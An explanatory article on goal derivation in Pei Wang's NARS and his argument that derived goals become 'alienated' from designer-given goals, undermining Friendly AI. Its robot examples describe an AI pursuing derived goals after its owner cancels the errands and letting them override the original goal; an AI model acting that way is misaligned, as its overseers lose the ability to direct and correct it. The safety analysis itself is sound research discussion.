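# Derived goals and goal alienation in the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS)

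## What NARS is and why its goals became a safety question

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can take on problems of any kind, including ones its makers never prepared it for. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, designed NARS and made it the subject of his 1995 doctoral dissertation. The system learns about the world from its own limited experience. Its designer or user supplies only the first goals, and it produces new ones as it runs. Wang thinks nobody can count on the first goals to control what the system does once it has added many of its own, because a goal it produces can lose its tie to the goal it came from. He calls this process goal alienation, and around 2012 he used it to argue against a programme that aimed to make advanced AI safe by getting its goals right in advance.

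### Intelligence as adaptation

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The definition grew out of a contrast with ordinary computing, in which a programmer specifies the output for each input, finds an algorithm that produces it, and implements that algorithm. Wang observes that this approach fails if nobody can specify the problem this way, nobody has an algorithm for it, or the algorithm needs more time or memory than the machine has. People handle such problems reasonably well every day, and Wang takes the word "intelligence" to refer to that ability.

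The second half of the definition is called the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR), and it has three requirements. The system must be finite, meaning that its speed and memory stay roughly constant, so it has to ration them. It must work in real time, which means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and that an answer becomes less useful the later it comes. It must also be open to any task, so people can tell it anything or ask anything of it, as long as the message is in a form it can read. A household robot under AIKR would have to handle an unforeseen request halfway through another job, using the memory it already has.

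AIKR is a stronger condition than the claim that minds have limits. Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality already described people as choosing with limited information and time. Wang notes that a limited system could cope by refusing every task outside its range, but the openness requirement rules that out. The opposite extreme from NARS is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises its expected reward with unlimited computing power. Wang says the AIXI approach addresses a different problem, and he does not call it wrong.

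Two consequences of the definition matter for safety. First, under AIKR no solution is guaranteed to work, because the future may differ from the past and the system never has time to consider everything relevant. Second, "adaptation" refers to the attempt, whatever its result. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience and thereby makes things worse still counts as adaptive, and so as intelligent, in Wang's sense. The opposite of intelligence on this view is a fixed ability. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls anything that always gives the same solution to the same problem an "instinctive system", including simple animals and conventional programs.

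### Beliefs without axioms

An axiom is a statement that a reasoning system accepts at the outset and never gives up. Mathematical logic derives everything else from axioms. Many AI systems follow this arrangement only partly, and Wang calls them "semi-axiomatic". In NARS, no belief about the world is an axiom.

Take the belief that ravens are black, an example from the lecture notes *NARS as an AGI*. A black raven is positive evidence, a raven of any other colour is negative evidence, and a bird that is not a raven has no bearing. Write $w^+$ for the amount of positive evidence and $w$ for all the evidence, positive and negative together. The belief's truth-value is then a pair of numbers, frequency and confidence:

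$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

The constant $k$ is usually 1. Suppose the system has seen three ravens, all of them black. The frequency is 3/3 = 1, and the confidence is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the system then sees a white raven, the frequency drops to 3/4 = 0.75, while the confidence rises to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. NARS treats the white raven as a fourth observation and keeps the belief, which is now weaker but based on more evidence, whereas a system with "all ravens are black" as an axiom would face a contradiction.

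Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief. Confidence measures how stable that share is as new evidence arrives. If three of four observed ravens are black, the frequency is 0.75, and a fifth raven will move it to 0.8 or 0.6. If 75 of a hundred are black, the frequency is still 0.75, but the confidence is about 0.99, and one more raven shifts the frequency by less than a hundredth. Since the evidence is always finite, confidence can approach 1 but never reach it, so, as *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains, absolute truth exists in NARS only as a limit. A larger $k$ makes confidence grow more slowly. Four ravens give a confidence of 0.8 when $k$ is 1 but only 0.5 when $k$ is 4. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) calls $k$ a "personality parameter".

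Xu (2026) explains in *Anti-Goal Reasoning* that a truth-value in NARS either arrives with the input or comes from an inference. The system does not count evidence for every belief, but evidence counts define what the numbers mean, much as a standard metre defines what a length means. Brady (2026) gives an example in *DriftScript*, a paper on a programming language for NARS. The system is told that robins are birds and that birds are animals, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. It concludes that robins are animals, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.81, the product of the two confidences. Confidence therefore falls with each deduction in a chain. It rises when the system finds two judgments of the same statement that rest on separate evidence, because a revision rule pools them. If their evidence overlaps, the system picks one of the two to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

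The grammar, inference rules and control routines of NARS are mostly built in, and experience changes only some adjustable parameters in them. Everything the system acquires by running remains open to revision, and Wang includes beliefs, desires, skills and goals in this category. Making one goal an axiom would therefore require an exception to the design of the whole system.

### Tasks, and two ways of sorting goals

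NARS does everything by processing tasks, which are sentences in a formal language called Narsese. There are three basic kinds. A judgment is a statement with a truth-value, such as "a robin is a kind of bird", which the system absorbs into its beliefs. A question asks how true a statement is, or which term would complete it. A goal is a statement for the system to make true by acting, for example that a certain door is open. Each goal has a desire-value, which sums up the evidence that the event it describes is desirable to the system. The 2020 design document *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0*, by Wang, Hammer and colleagues, adds a fourth type, the query, but treats it as a special kind of question about how desirable something is.

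Under AIKR, the system seldom finishes with a goal permanently. It achieves most goals only in part, and what it achieves can be undone, as when a door it has opened closes again. Old tasks remain as new ones arrive, and they all compete for processing time. Each task has a priority, a number that sets its share of that time and decays over time. When a store is full, the system removes the item with the lowest priority.

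Wang distinguishes original goals, which a designer or user gives to the system, from derived goals, which the system produces itself from a goal it already has and a belief about how to achieve it. The system has to derive goals because no single action accomplishes anything as large as "survive" or "serve people", two of the examples in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Wang likewise counts humans' innate drives as original and all their other motives, intentions and objectives as derived.

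Writers on AI safety more often sort goals by why an agent wants them. An agent wants a final (or terminal) goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between original and derived goals, because the two coincide in the simplest case. Suppose an owner tells a robot to keep the house warm, and the robot, believing that closed doors hold the heat in, sets itself the goal of closing the doors. Keeping the house warm is both an original and a final goal, and closing the doors is both derived and instrumental.

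The pairs do not always match. The owner might also tell the robot to draw the curtains and explain that this is for warmth. Drawing the curtains is then an original goal, since the owner supplied it, but a robot that has understood the explanation pursues it only as a means. Or the robot might keep closing doors in July, when nobody needs the heat. Closing the door is still a derived goal, because its origin cannot change, but it no longer serves any other goal, and the robot pursues it as though it were final. Wang gives human examples of this second case, writing that people play games and listen to music "just for fun", whatever further purpose those activities originally had.

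### The setting in 2012

General intelligence was unfashionable for much of the time Wang was developing NARS. Mainstream AI had turned to practical problems and single abilities, and according to Wang, "thinking machines" had become a nearly taboo topic. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, complained to *Wired* in 2008 that "only a small community has concentrated on general intelligence". That community began its own conference series the same year. Wang co-edited the first proceedings, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists a paper at the December 2012 conference in Oxford on managing the motivations of AGI systems.

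The Singularity Institute was a non-profit that studied the safety of AGI. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, published a series of written interviews with these researchers, including one with Ben Goertzel, the founder of the conference series, in January 2012 (*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*) and one with Wang that April (*Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*). The Institute advocated research on Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's programme for designing an AI whose beneficial goals stay stable as it modifies itself. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe the proposal as making an AI's goal system "want what we want" before the AI improves itself beyond human control. People may have no further chance to correct a machine's goals once it can rewrite itself faster than they can follow, so the goals have to be right beforehand and survive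 every later rewrite.

Muehlhauser and Helm thought the difficulty lay in specifying human values, which are complex and which nobody knows how to write down. Wang shared that doubt, but his main objection, as he told Muehlhauser, was that even perfectly specified original goals would be only a starting point, because an adaptive system's goals change with its experience. He thought a friendly AI would come mainly from "proper education, not proper design".

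Muehlhauser and Wang also meant different things by "intelligence". Muehlhauser meant an agent's capacity to use resources efficiently to shape the world according to its preferences, so a machine that pursued one unchanging goal with great skill would easily qualify. Wang held that a machine whose goals, knowledge and resources were all fixed would be an ordinary computer, with no intelligence at all. His claim about intelligent systems therefore depends partly on his definition, which he presents as a working definition, a choice of research target that others need not share. Accepting it would still leave open whether the powerful machines people build will resemble NARS in the relevant ways.

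### NARS today

NARS is still a research system. The reasoning core of its open-source implementation, OpenNARS, is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code. A separate version written in C, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), emphasises speed and practical use. Brady has adapted ONA into DriftNARS, a library that other software can embed. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) uses ONA to run and check the programs in a benchmark for language reasoning.

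The theory is also still changing, including its treatment of goals. Wang published a second edition of his book on the system's logic in 2025. In July 2026 Xu, also at Temple, pointed out that the logic had a clear way to represent an event the system should bring about but no settled way to represent one it should avoid, and proposed a remedy. In the 2020 design document, Wang and colleagues described the language and the logic as relatively stable and the control mechanism as still under study. The control mechanism selects which task gets attention at each step, so it strongly affects how much any goal, original or derived, influences what the system does.

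## How NARS derives a goal and then treats it separately

A delivery robot that runs on NARS might have the goal "parcel delivered". When the system turns to this goal, it first checks its beliefs to see whether the parcel has already arrived. If it has, the goal needs no work for now and the system moves on to another task. Otherwise, the system checks whether the goal is an operation, meaning an action the robot can perform directly, such as turning its wheels or closing its gripper. If it were, the system would run the routine that comes with that operation. No single routine delivers a parcel, so the system has to look for another event that would help bring about the delivery.

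### Reasoning backwards from a goal

If the system has the goal C and believes that A leads to C, it can propose A as a new goal. The robot might believe that a charged battery leads to delivered parcels, which makes "battery charged" a candidate goal. More generally, Xu states that the system may derive a new goal from an old goal and a belief if, reasoning forwards, it could use the same belief to infer the old goal's event from the new one's. The system can therefore use every prediction rule in the logic to find means to its goals as well.

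*Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (Wang and Hammer, 2015) gives the typical form of a belief about an action as "(condition, operation) ⇒ consequence". For example, the robot may believe that if it is at the dock and switches on the charger, its battery will charge. Once "battery charged" is a goal, the system uses this belief to derive the goal "robot at the dock". When the robot reaches the dock, "switch on the charger" also becomes a goal, and because it is an operation, the robot carries it out. A chain of derived goals can also end at a condition that already holds, or stop because the system does not know how to bring about the next condition.

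A candidate goal is not necessarily a good one. The beliefs behind it summarise limited experience, and each covers only some of an action's conditions and effects. Some beliefs come from induction or analogy, and a goal based on one of these is an educated guess. Wang and Hammer note that derived goals may also conflict, even when the original goals are all consistent, because the system usually picks a means to one goal without considering its effects on the others. For example, driving to the dock makes sense for a robot with a long delivery ahead, but not while someone is relying on it to hold a door open.

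### Desire-value

Because of these clashes, NARS does not immediately pursue every goal it derives. *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out that a system that did so might discover afterwards that it had destroyed something more important. Deriving "battery charged" therefore only adjusts the system's assessment of how desirable a charged battery is, and the system decides later whether to pursue it. Wang's course notes, *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, prescribe the same first step for goals that come from a user.

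The assessment is the event's desire-value, a pair of numbers with the same names as in a truth-value, frequency and confidence. Write $D$ for the overall desired state, the state of affairs that would satisfy all the system's goals. The desire-value of an event $S$ is then the truth-value of the statement "$S$ implies $D$":

$$\text{desire}(S) = \text{truth}(S \Rightarrow D)$$

An event's desirability is thus separate from its truth. The robot can be nearly certain that its battery is flat and also have strong evidence that a charged battery would be desirable. Wang and Hammer explain the two numbers through an idealised count, in which each consequence of the event counts as positive evidence if it is good for the system's goals and negative evidence if it is bad. If nine of ten consequences were good, the frequency would be 0.9 and the confidence about 0.91. Defining desire this way lets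 NARS reuse the arithmetic it already has for beliefs.

An event can have a desire-value without being a goal. *NAL Specification*, a reference document for the system's logic, gives every statement a desire-value because any statement may become a goal later. If the system has no evidence about an event's desirability, the desire-value's confidence is 0, and the event is neither wanted nor unwanted.

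### The desired state is virtual

Wang and Hammer call $D$ "virtual". It appears in the definition, but the system's memory does not contain it, and its content is left unspecified. It serves only in the conceptual design, where it gives desire-values a meaning and yields formulas for calculating them. The *NAL Specification* compares this with the way the logic defines truth-values. A belief's truth-value is how strongly it is implied by an imagined statement that represents all the available evidence, which the system does not store either. A desire-value differs in that it relates a statement to what it leads to rather than to its source.

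Because $D$ is virtual, the system cannot look it up, test a plan against it or derive goals from it. Xu makes part of this explicit by defining $D$ so that it implies only itself. $D$ is therefore not a supreme goal at the top of the system. The robot assesses charging against whichever particular goal it is considering at the time, and takes other goals into account only if it gets to them.

The closest thing to $D$ in the 2020 design document for OpenNARS is a measure called "satisfaction", a running average of how fully the system has achieved the goals it recently worked on. Wang and colleagues say that this measure and a few similar ones act in a sense as "innate goals", but they rule out making any of them a "supergoal" that would override the rest.

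Wang and Hammer add that the exact content of $D$ does not matter to a calculation, as long as it is the same each time $D$ appears. This condition is easy to meet within one inference step but harder over a robot's working life, because $D$ summarises the system's current goals, which change. If the owner cancels all deliveries, $D$ changes, but a desire-value calculated last week stays the same, so it measures how well an event served goals that the system no longer has.

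### How desire passes from a goal to its means

The definition of desire-value also settles how much of a goal's desirability its means should inherit. Suppose the belief "A leads to C" has the truth-value $(f_1; c_1)$ and the goal C has the desire-value $(f_2; c_2)$. Xu rewrites the goal as the statement "C implies $D$". Together with the belief, this makes a chain from A through C to $D$, and the ordinary deduction rule gives a truth-value for "A implies $D$". By definition, that is the desire-value of A:

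$$f = f_1 f_2, \qquad c = f_1 f_2 c_1 c_2$$

The premises' frequencies reduce the derived goal's confidence as well as its frequency. If A seldom leads to C, the desirability of C is only weak evidence about the desirability of A, which might help or harm the system's goals in some other way. Xu notes that some earlier practice calculated the confidence as $c_1 c_2$ alone, without the frequencies, and argues that existing implementations may not have justified their formulas well. However, *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) already gives the full product for ONA.

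The system may derive the same event from several goals. The revision rule then pools the evidence, just as it does for beliefs. When the constant $k$ has its usual value of 1, a confidence of $c$ corresponds to an amount of evidence $w = c/(1-c)$. The rule adds up the positive and negative evidence separately across the derivations, then converts the totals back into a frequency and a confidence.

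To reach a decision, the system condenses the pair into a single number, the expected desirability:

$$d = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5$$

With no evidence, $d$ is 0.5, and it moves towards the frequency as evidence accumulates. The system pursues the event if $d$ exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold makes the system more cautious because it requires more evidence. *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021) describes the threshold as a constant that future versions could vary with the context. An original goal with the desire-value (1.0; 0.9) has a $d$ of 0.95 and immediately exceeds all but the highest thresholds. A derived goal usually needs support from several derivations first.

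In standard decision theory, an agent lists its available actions and takes the one with the highest expected value. NARS decides separately whether to pursue each candidate, so it may pursue several means to the same goal, or none. It also has no fixed function that scores every situation, because Wang and Hammer think a system with many changing goals usually cannot have one.

ONA applies the threshold at a different point. In Hammer's account, the program evaluates all the operations that might achieve a goal in the current circumstances and runs the best one if its desirability exceeds the threshold. If none does, the program derives the missing conditions as new goals, which compete for attention without having to pass the threshold.

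### An illustrative example: two errands and one battery

Suppose the robot has two original goals, "parcel delivered" and "building patrolled", each with the desire-value (1.0; 0.9). It believes that a charged battery leads to a delivered parcel and that a charged battery leads to a patrolled building, each with the truth-value (0.9; 0.5). The threshold is 0.7. These numbers are invented, and the calculation follows the formulas above.

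From the delivery goal, the system derives "battery charged" with a frequency of 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405. Its expected desirability is 0.405 × 0.4 + 0.5, or about 0.66, which is too low for the robot to act on. The patrol goal gives the same result. Each derivation counts as 0.405/0.595 = 0.68 units of evidence, where one unit is a single clear observation. Pooling the two derivations gives 1.36 units, a confidence of 1.36/2.36 = 0.58 and an expected desirability of 0.73. The robot now pursues a charged battery, which it would not have done for either goal alone.

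| Situation | Frequency | Confidence | Expected desirability | Above 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from one errand | 0.90 | 0.405 | 0.66 | No |
| Derived from both errands | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Both errands then deleted | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 0.11 units of contrary evidence added | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.698 | No |

If the owner now deletes both errands, the expected desirability of "battery charged" stays at 0.73, because the formulas use only evidence, and removing a goal is not evidence against anything derived from it. The robot keeps trying to charge its battery even though the delivery and patrol have been cancelled. Changes to the beliefs used in the derivation also have no immediate effect. If the robot later learns that charging does not help with deliveries, the stored desire-value stays the same until the system assesses charging again.

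Yet about a tenth of a unit of negative evidence, far less than one clear observation, is enough to bring the goal below the threshold. Such evidence can come from a conflicting goal. Suppose the charger hums and the robot also has the goal "corridor quiet" (1.0; 0.9). It believes, with the truth-value (0.2; 0.9), that charging leaves the corridor quiet. Deduction gives charging an additional desire-value of (0.2; 0.16), and pooling this with the other evidence lowers the expected desirability of charging to 0.69.

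In the extreme case, however, the deduction formula would not register the conflict. If charging never left the corridor quiet, the frequency of the belief would be 0, and so would the derived confidence. Xu's proposal to represent events to avoid separately from goals would fix this, because noise would then count against charging at full strength.

The system can pool the two derivations only if their evidence is separate, as it would be if the robot learned one belief on delivery runs and the other on patrols. If both beliefs came from the same trip, the expected desirability would stay at 0.66. For the same reason, deriving the battery goal a hundred times from one errand and one unchanged belief would not make the system more confident that charging is desirable.

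The older formula for confidence leads to the same decisions here. Using $c_1 c_2$ gives an expected desirability of 0.68 for one errand and 0.75 for both.

### Priority and forgetting

A desire-value determines whether an event is worth pursuing, but how much processing time the system spends on it depends mainly on priority. The 2020 design gives each task a durability, which controls how fast its priority decays, and a quality, which sets a minimum for that priority. A task with a priority of 0.9 and a durability of 0.8 would drop to 0.72 after one period and to about 0.29 after five, unless something raised it again. The priority also falls as the system makes progress on the task, though seldom to zero, since a better solution may still be found.

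OpenNARS selects tasks at random, with a probability roughly proportional to each task's priority. Wang and colleagues reject a strict ranking because low-priority tasks might never be selected, even though their priority may be based on poor information. Random selection occasionally gives such a task a chance to prove useful. ONA instead uses a strict ranking. *‘OpenNARS for Applications’* (Hammer and Lofthouse, 2020) describes a fixed-size queue from which the program takes the highest-priority events.

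Forgetting in NARS can mean a gradual loss of rank or outright removal. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that the system stops working on a task when the task loses the competition for resources, whether or not the system has solved it. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that a very long-lived system may lose even its original goals, and they suggest that users can counter this by entering those goals again from time to time.

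In ONA, a derived goal starts with a lower priority than its parent because its initial priority is the product of several factors, including the parent's priority. OpenNARS also calculates a new task's priority from those of the goal and the belief that produced it. The priorities of the parent and the derived goal can then diverge, since the parent's continues to decay while the derived goal's can rise whenever the system derives it again. OpenNARS merges duplicates into a single task whose priority is at least as high as either had before.

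Both of the robot's errands require a charged battery, so "battery charged" could outrank each of them over a busy week. Repeated derivation can thus give a goal more processing time even when it adds no new evidence that the goal is desirable. This is especially likely for a goal shared by many plans.

### What NARS remembers about a goal's origin

NARS keeps some information about where a derived goal came from. In ONA, every event has a stamp, a set of identifiers for the input it is based on. Hammer and Lofthouse use the stamp to prevent the program from combining two premises that share evidence. OpenNARS also records the evidence behind each desire. After combining two desires, it may keep both original entries alongside the combined one in a small table for that event. Hahm and colleagues call what remains a "limited record" of a goal's origins.

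The 2020 design has no mechanism for updating a derived goal when its parent changes. When "parcel delivered" disappears, the program does not search its memory for goals that came from it. The entries it keeps would sometimes be enough to correct those goals. For example, a program could discard the delivery's contribution to "battery charged", recalculate, and get 0.66 again, which is below the threshold. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang explains that always remembering and consulting how goals derive from one another would be very inefficient for a system with limited resources, and perhaps impossible.

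OpenNARS stores the task of achieving an event separately from the event's desire-value. If the system drops the task to make room for others, it stops working on that task, but the desire-value can remain in memory and affect later decisions.

Many other systems organise their goals as a tree, with the original goal at the root and the means to it as branches. A robot of this kind would have a separate "battery charged" branch under each errand. Cancelling both the delivery and the patrol would remove both branches, and the robot would then have no reason to charge. Wang compares this with a subroutine, a piece of a conventional program that runs only as part of the routine that called it. In NARS, "battery charged" would remain after both cancellations and compete for processing time like any other goal. Hahm and colleagues write that derived goals serve their parents but "also represent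 independent motivation".

This independence is useful in practice because other goals may still benefit from the same means when a parent goal is finished, abandoned or dormant, and a need that has passed may return. A robot that keeps its battery charged between errands is ready for the next one, whereas a robot with a strict goal tree would not start charging until the errand arrived. Wang also argues that a system with insufficient knowledge and resources cannot avoid this independence. The drawback is that the robot may keep charging when it no longer helps anyone, for instance while occupying a dock that another robot needs.

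### Desires that fade with time

The battery example assumes that a desire-value lasts until new evidence changes it. This fits the grammar in the *NAL Specification*, which allows judgments and questions to carry a tense, but not goals. The program ONA instead treats goals as events with a time of occurrence. In Hammer's account, when ONA combines an event with one from another time, it multiplies the first event's confidence by $\beta^{|\Delta t|}$ and leaves its frequency unchanged. Here $\Delta t$ is the time between the two events and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the rate of decay.

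This discount would soon change the outcome of the example. With a frequency of 0.9, the battery goal needs a confidence above 0.5 to exceed the threshold of 0.7, and the pooled evidence gives it only 0.58. If $\beta$ were 0.9 and the program applied the discount to the pooled desire, its confidence would fall to 0.52 after one time step and 0.47 after two. The expected desirability would then be 0.69, and the robot would stop trying to charge. The two errands together might also never reach the threshold. If the robot derived the battery goal from the patrol five steps after deriving it from the delivery, the discounted total would fall just short of 0.7.

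The *NAL Specification* has another way to handle a value that holds for a particular moment, which is to convert it into a timeless value with lower confidence. With $k$ at 1, a confidence of $c$ becomes $c/(c+1)$. For the battery goal, this would lower the confidence from 0.58 to 0.37 and the expected desirability to 0.65.

In a program like ONA, a derived goal may therefore last only briefly after its parent goals are gone. While an errand is active, the system can keep deriving "battery charged" from it. Once both errands are gone, the derivations stop and the old desire fades, unless some other goal also requires a charged battery. Hammer and Lofthouse's description of what ONA stores about each event is consistent with this, since it includes a lasting belief about the event but no lasting desire.

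Fading still does not restore the link between a derived goal and its parent. The derived goal's confidence falls over time whether or not the delivery is still pending, and until it had fallen far enough, the robot would go on charging for errands that no longer existed. The belief that a charged battery leads to finished patrols outlasts the desire, because ONA stores beliefs of this form without a date. Any later goal that this belief connects to a charged battery can make "battery charged" a goal again.

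## Wang's case that no top-level goal can stay in charge

A robot that keeps charging after its errands are gone wastes some electricity, but Wang thinks the same process can do more harm. *A General Theory of Intelligence* says that in goal alienation, the link between a derived goal and its parent becomes "merely historical". The system derived one from the other, but achieving the derived goal now has little to do with the parent and may even prevent the parent from being achieved. Suppose the robot adopted the goal "battery charged" so that it could make deliveries, and that goal has since become stronger than the delivery goal. If a parcel is due at noon, the robot might stay at the dock until half past twelve and miss the delivery, even though it had enough charge for the trip.

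If this can happen to any derived goal, the goals a designer supplies do not determine what the system will do. Wang therefore concluded in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, his paper for the December 2012 conference in Oxford, that input goals are important but "not the dominating factor" in how AI affects society, and that this makes many earlier proposals for ethical AI "mostly irrelevant".

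### When one goal can stand for all the others

In ordinary software, a top-level goal does stay in charge. A sorting program, for example, has one goal, a sorted list, which its designer chose in advance. The program can reach that goal, and it stops when it does. Larger programs split their goals into trees of subgoals, but Wang gives three reasons why an analyst can usually consider only the root of each tree. First, the program creates every subgoal as a means to the root goal. Second, if the designer got the derivation right, the subgoals have no effects that would surprise someone who knows the effects of the root goal. Third, subgoals exist only while the root goal does.

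A general-purpose system also creates subgoals as means to an end, but Wang argues that it loses the other two guarantees, because its subgoals can have effects that nobody could infer from the root goal and can outlast that goal.

### The four premises

Wang's argument combines four claims. They support different conclusions, so it helps to take them separately.

One claim is that a system with limited resources cannot store and consult every derivation. By itself, this shows that the system will sometimes pursue a goal without knowing whether the reason for it still holds, but it does not show that the goal has stopped being useful. A robot with no records of its derivations would still be serving its original goals if all its beliefs were true and all the parent goals were still active.

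The beliefs behind a derivation may also be false, so a derived goal may be unrelated to its parent or incompatible with it. *A General Theory of Intelligence* applies this to "super goals" such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. A system could derive all its goals from benign ones and still do something evil, because a step it took towards a good end made that end impossible. Perfect records of the derivations would not prevent this. But a false belief by itself produces only a mistaken plan. For example, a robot that drives to the wrong address is still trying to deliver the parcel, and it can turn round when it discovers the error.

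Another claim is that a derived goal can be worth keeping after its parent has gone, because other or later goals may need it. A system with insufficient knowledge cannot tell whether the goal still has value just by checking whether its parent is active, so deleting the two together would waste some of what the system has learned. This gives designers a reason to let derived goals become independent even when memory is plentiful. But this argument alone supports something weaker than independence. The robot could keep the belief that a charged battery is useful and drop the goal until an errand needed it. And if the robot keeps the goal because it will probably help with later errands, those errands still justify the goal.

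Finally, Wang claims that new goals keep arising that "cannot be logically reduced" to the earlier ones. A derived goal comes from a goal and a belief, and the belief comes from experience, so nobody can work out the derived goal from the original goals alone. Two robots with the same program and the same original goals would soon have different derived goals if they worked in different buildings. Wang concludes that the set of goals never repeats or settles down, and that no probability distribution can describe how it changes. This supports the claim that a designer who knows only the original goals cannot list the goals the system will have later, but it is not evidence that derived goals will conflict with the original ones. For example, a robot that learns to avoid a lift that often jams has acquired a goal nobody foresaw, and its deliveries go better as a result.

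The four claims are much stronger together. Some derived goals will harm their parents because the beliefs behind them are false. The system will not always detect this, because its records are incomplete. Deleting derived goals along with their parents would remove goals the system still needs, and it would not have saved the noon delivery, whose parent goal was still active. The designer could not have ruled out the harmful goals beforehand either, since they depend on experience the system had not yet had.

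This is a good argument that alienation can happen and that no practical check will catch every case. We can infer much less from it about how often alienation happens, because that depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are and how much effort it spends checking them, and Wang doesn't estimate either.

Wang accepts that a system's goals can be combined mathematically into a single top-level goal, just as several physical forces add up to one resultant. But this combined goal changes whenever the individual goals do, and he thinks designing or analysing a system in terms of it would be very difficult. He therefore advises against building general intelligence in frameworks that assume a single goal, including reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward. His argument answers those who define the top-level goal as the sum of all the system's goals, but it does not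 show that a system with one fixed measure of success would fail to keep to it.

### The four properties of goals

The Oxford paper describes the goals of a general system as persistent, mutually restricting, variable and spontaneous.

A persistent goal can never be finished for good. Wang's examples are protecting itself and acquiring resources. The system has to guard its progress towards such a goal, and it stops work when the result is good enough or further effort isn't worthwhile. Derived goals can be persistent too, so they can outlast the goals they were derived from. This makes persistence a problem for a permanent supreme goal, which it would otherwise suit well.

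Goals restrict each other when progress on one makes another harder to achieve. A robot that has to deliver parcels quickly and give way to everyone in the corridor will do at least one of these less well. Users may give the system conflicting goals from the start, and it may derive more itself.

The set of goals changes because the environment and the system's own needs change, and because the system keeps deriving new goals. Energy is Wang's example of an internal need. When the robot's battery runs low, charging may temporarily displace deliveries. Wang calls the few goals that influence the choice of action at a given moment "effective goals", and says these are the ones that matter for predicting what the system will do. A dormant goal may be more significant over the system's lifetime. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a safety goal, since it could be the system's most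 important goal and still be dormant when it is needed.

Wang is less consistent about how much goals vary. The Oxford paper denies that a system's goals converge to a stable state, whereas *A General Theory of Intelligence* says that a system may eventually develop a "relatively stable long-term goal complex", which forms part of its personality. The two statements are compatible if the broad pattern lasts while the details keep changing, as with a person's character. Even so, the book says that the dominant goals need not be original ones and that no goal stays dominant forever.

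A spontaneous goal comes more from the system's own history than from its design. Suppose the robot has been stuck in the lift three times at lunchtime and now aims to finish the upper floors by noon. Nobody gave the robot this goal or planned for it. Wang says that a system with complicated enough experience may have goals that "cannot be fairly attributed to anyone but the system itself". In the same paper, he holds designers and users responsible for the input goals, from which all the others derive. These two positions leave it unclear who should be held responsible for a harmful goal that the system derived from a harmless one.

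### Functional autonomy in people

In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport introduced the term "functional autonomy" for a motive that began as a means and came to be wanted for its own sake. Wang treats functional autonomy as the beginning of alienation. A derived goal first becomes independent of its parent goal, and it may then stop contributing to the parent or interfere with it.

Wang's main examples are human ones, including art, music and games, as well as the many successful scientists, artists, athletes and business people who love the work itself more than the money or fame it brings. He suggests that all the motives that distinguish people from other animals may be highly alienated from their biological roots. In *Rigid Flexibility*, his first book on NARS, Wang (2006) adds a social cause of alienation. A system living among others might learn to pursue a goal only because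 the others pursue it. He also describes the standard problems of AI research as "alienated subtasks", which researchers derived from the original question about intelligence through distorted beliefs.

These cases show that alienation can coexist with great ability and produce things people value. They are weaker evidence that every intelligent system must work this way.

The examples mix two processes. A scientist who took up chemistry to earn a living and came to love it fits Allport's description and resembles what happens in NARS. The long history that turned animal drives into human culture is different, because no individual started with the goal of spreading its genes, formed a belief about music and derived the goal of playing the violin. Wang says human nature has grown away from animal nature "at both the species level and the individual level", but only change within an individual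 resembles goal derivation.

The cases also allow another reading. Someone who plays chess "for fun" may want enjoyment as an end and chess only as a means to it, in which case chess now serves a different goal but hasn't become an end in itself. People also often abandon a means when they no longer need it. Someone looking for an umbrella, for example, usually stops when the rain does. So human psychology supports the claim that some derived goals become independent, but the claim that this must happen in any intelligent system has to rest on the premises about limited knowledge and resources.

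### The dilemma: ban alienation and ban intelligence

Friendly AI depends on the hope that an AI could, in Yudkowsky's words, "remain knowably stable in its goals" through many rounds of self-modification. Wang replies that only an axiomatic system with unlimited resources could accurately know the consequences of its actions. Defenders of stable goals answer that an agent that is uncertain about consequences can still have good reason to protect its final goals.

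A system could stay stable by deriving only goals that it could prove consistent with its original ones. *A General Theory of Intelligence* grants that someone could build such a system, but Wang thinks it would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer, which does only what its users literally ask. A proof needs premises that later experience cannot overturn, and a system under AIKR has no such premises about the world. A system that required such proofs would have to stay within problems for which its makers had already supplied all the relevant knowledge. Wang therefore concludes that to ban alienation "means to ban intelligence all together".

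The dilemma works against anyone who demands proof, but a designer could ask for less. The system might adopt a derived goal only on strong evidence, or regularly re-examine the goals that influence it most. The choice between accepting alienation and giving up intelligence leaves out such measures, which would reduce alienation without eliminating it.

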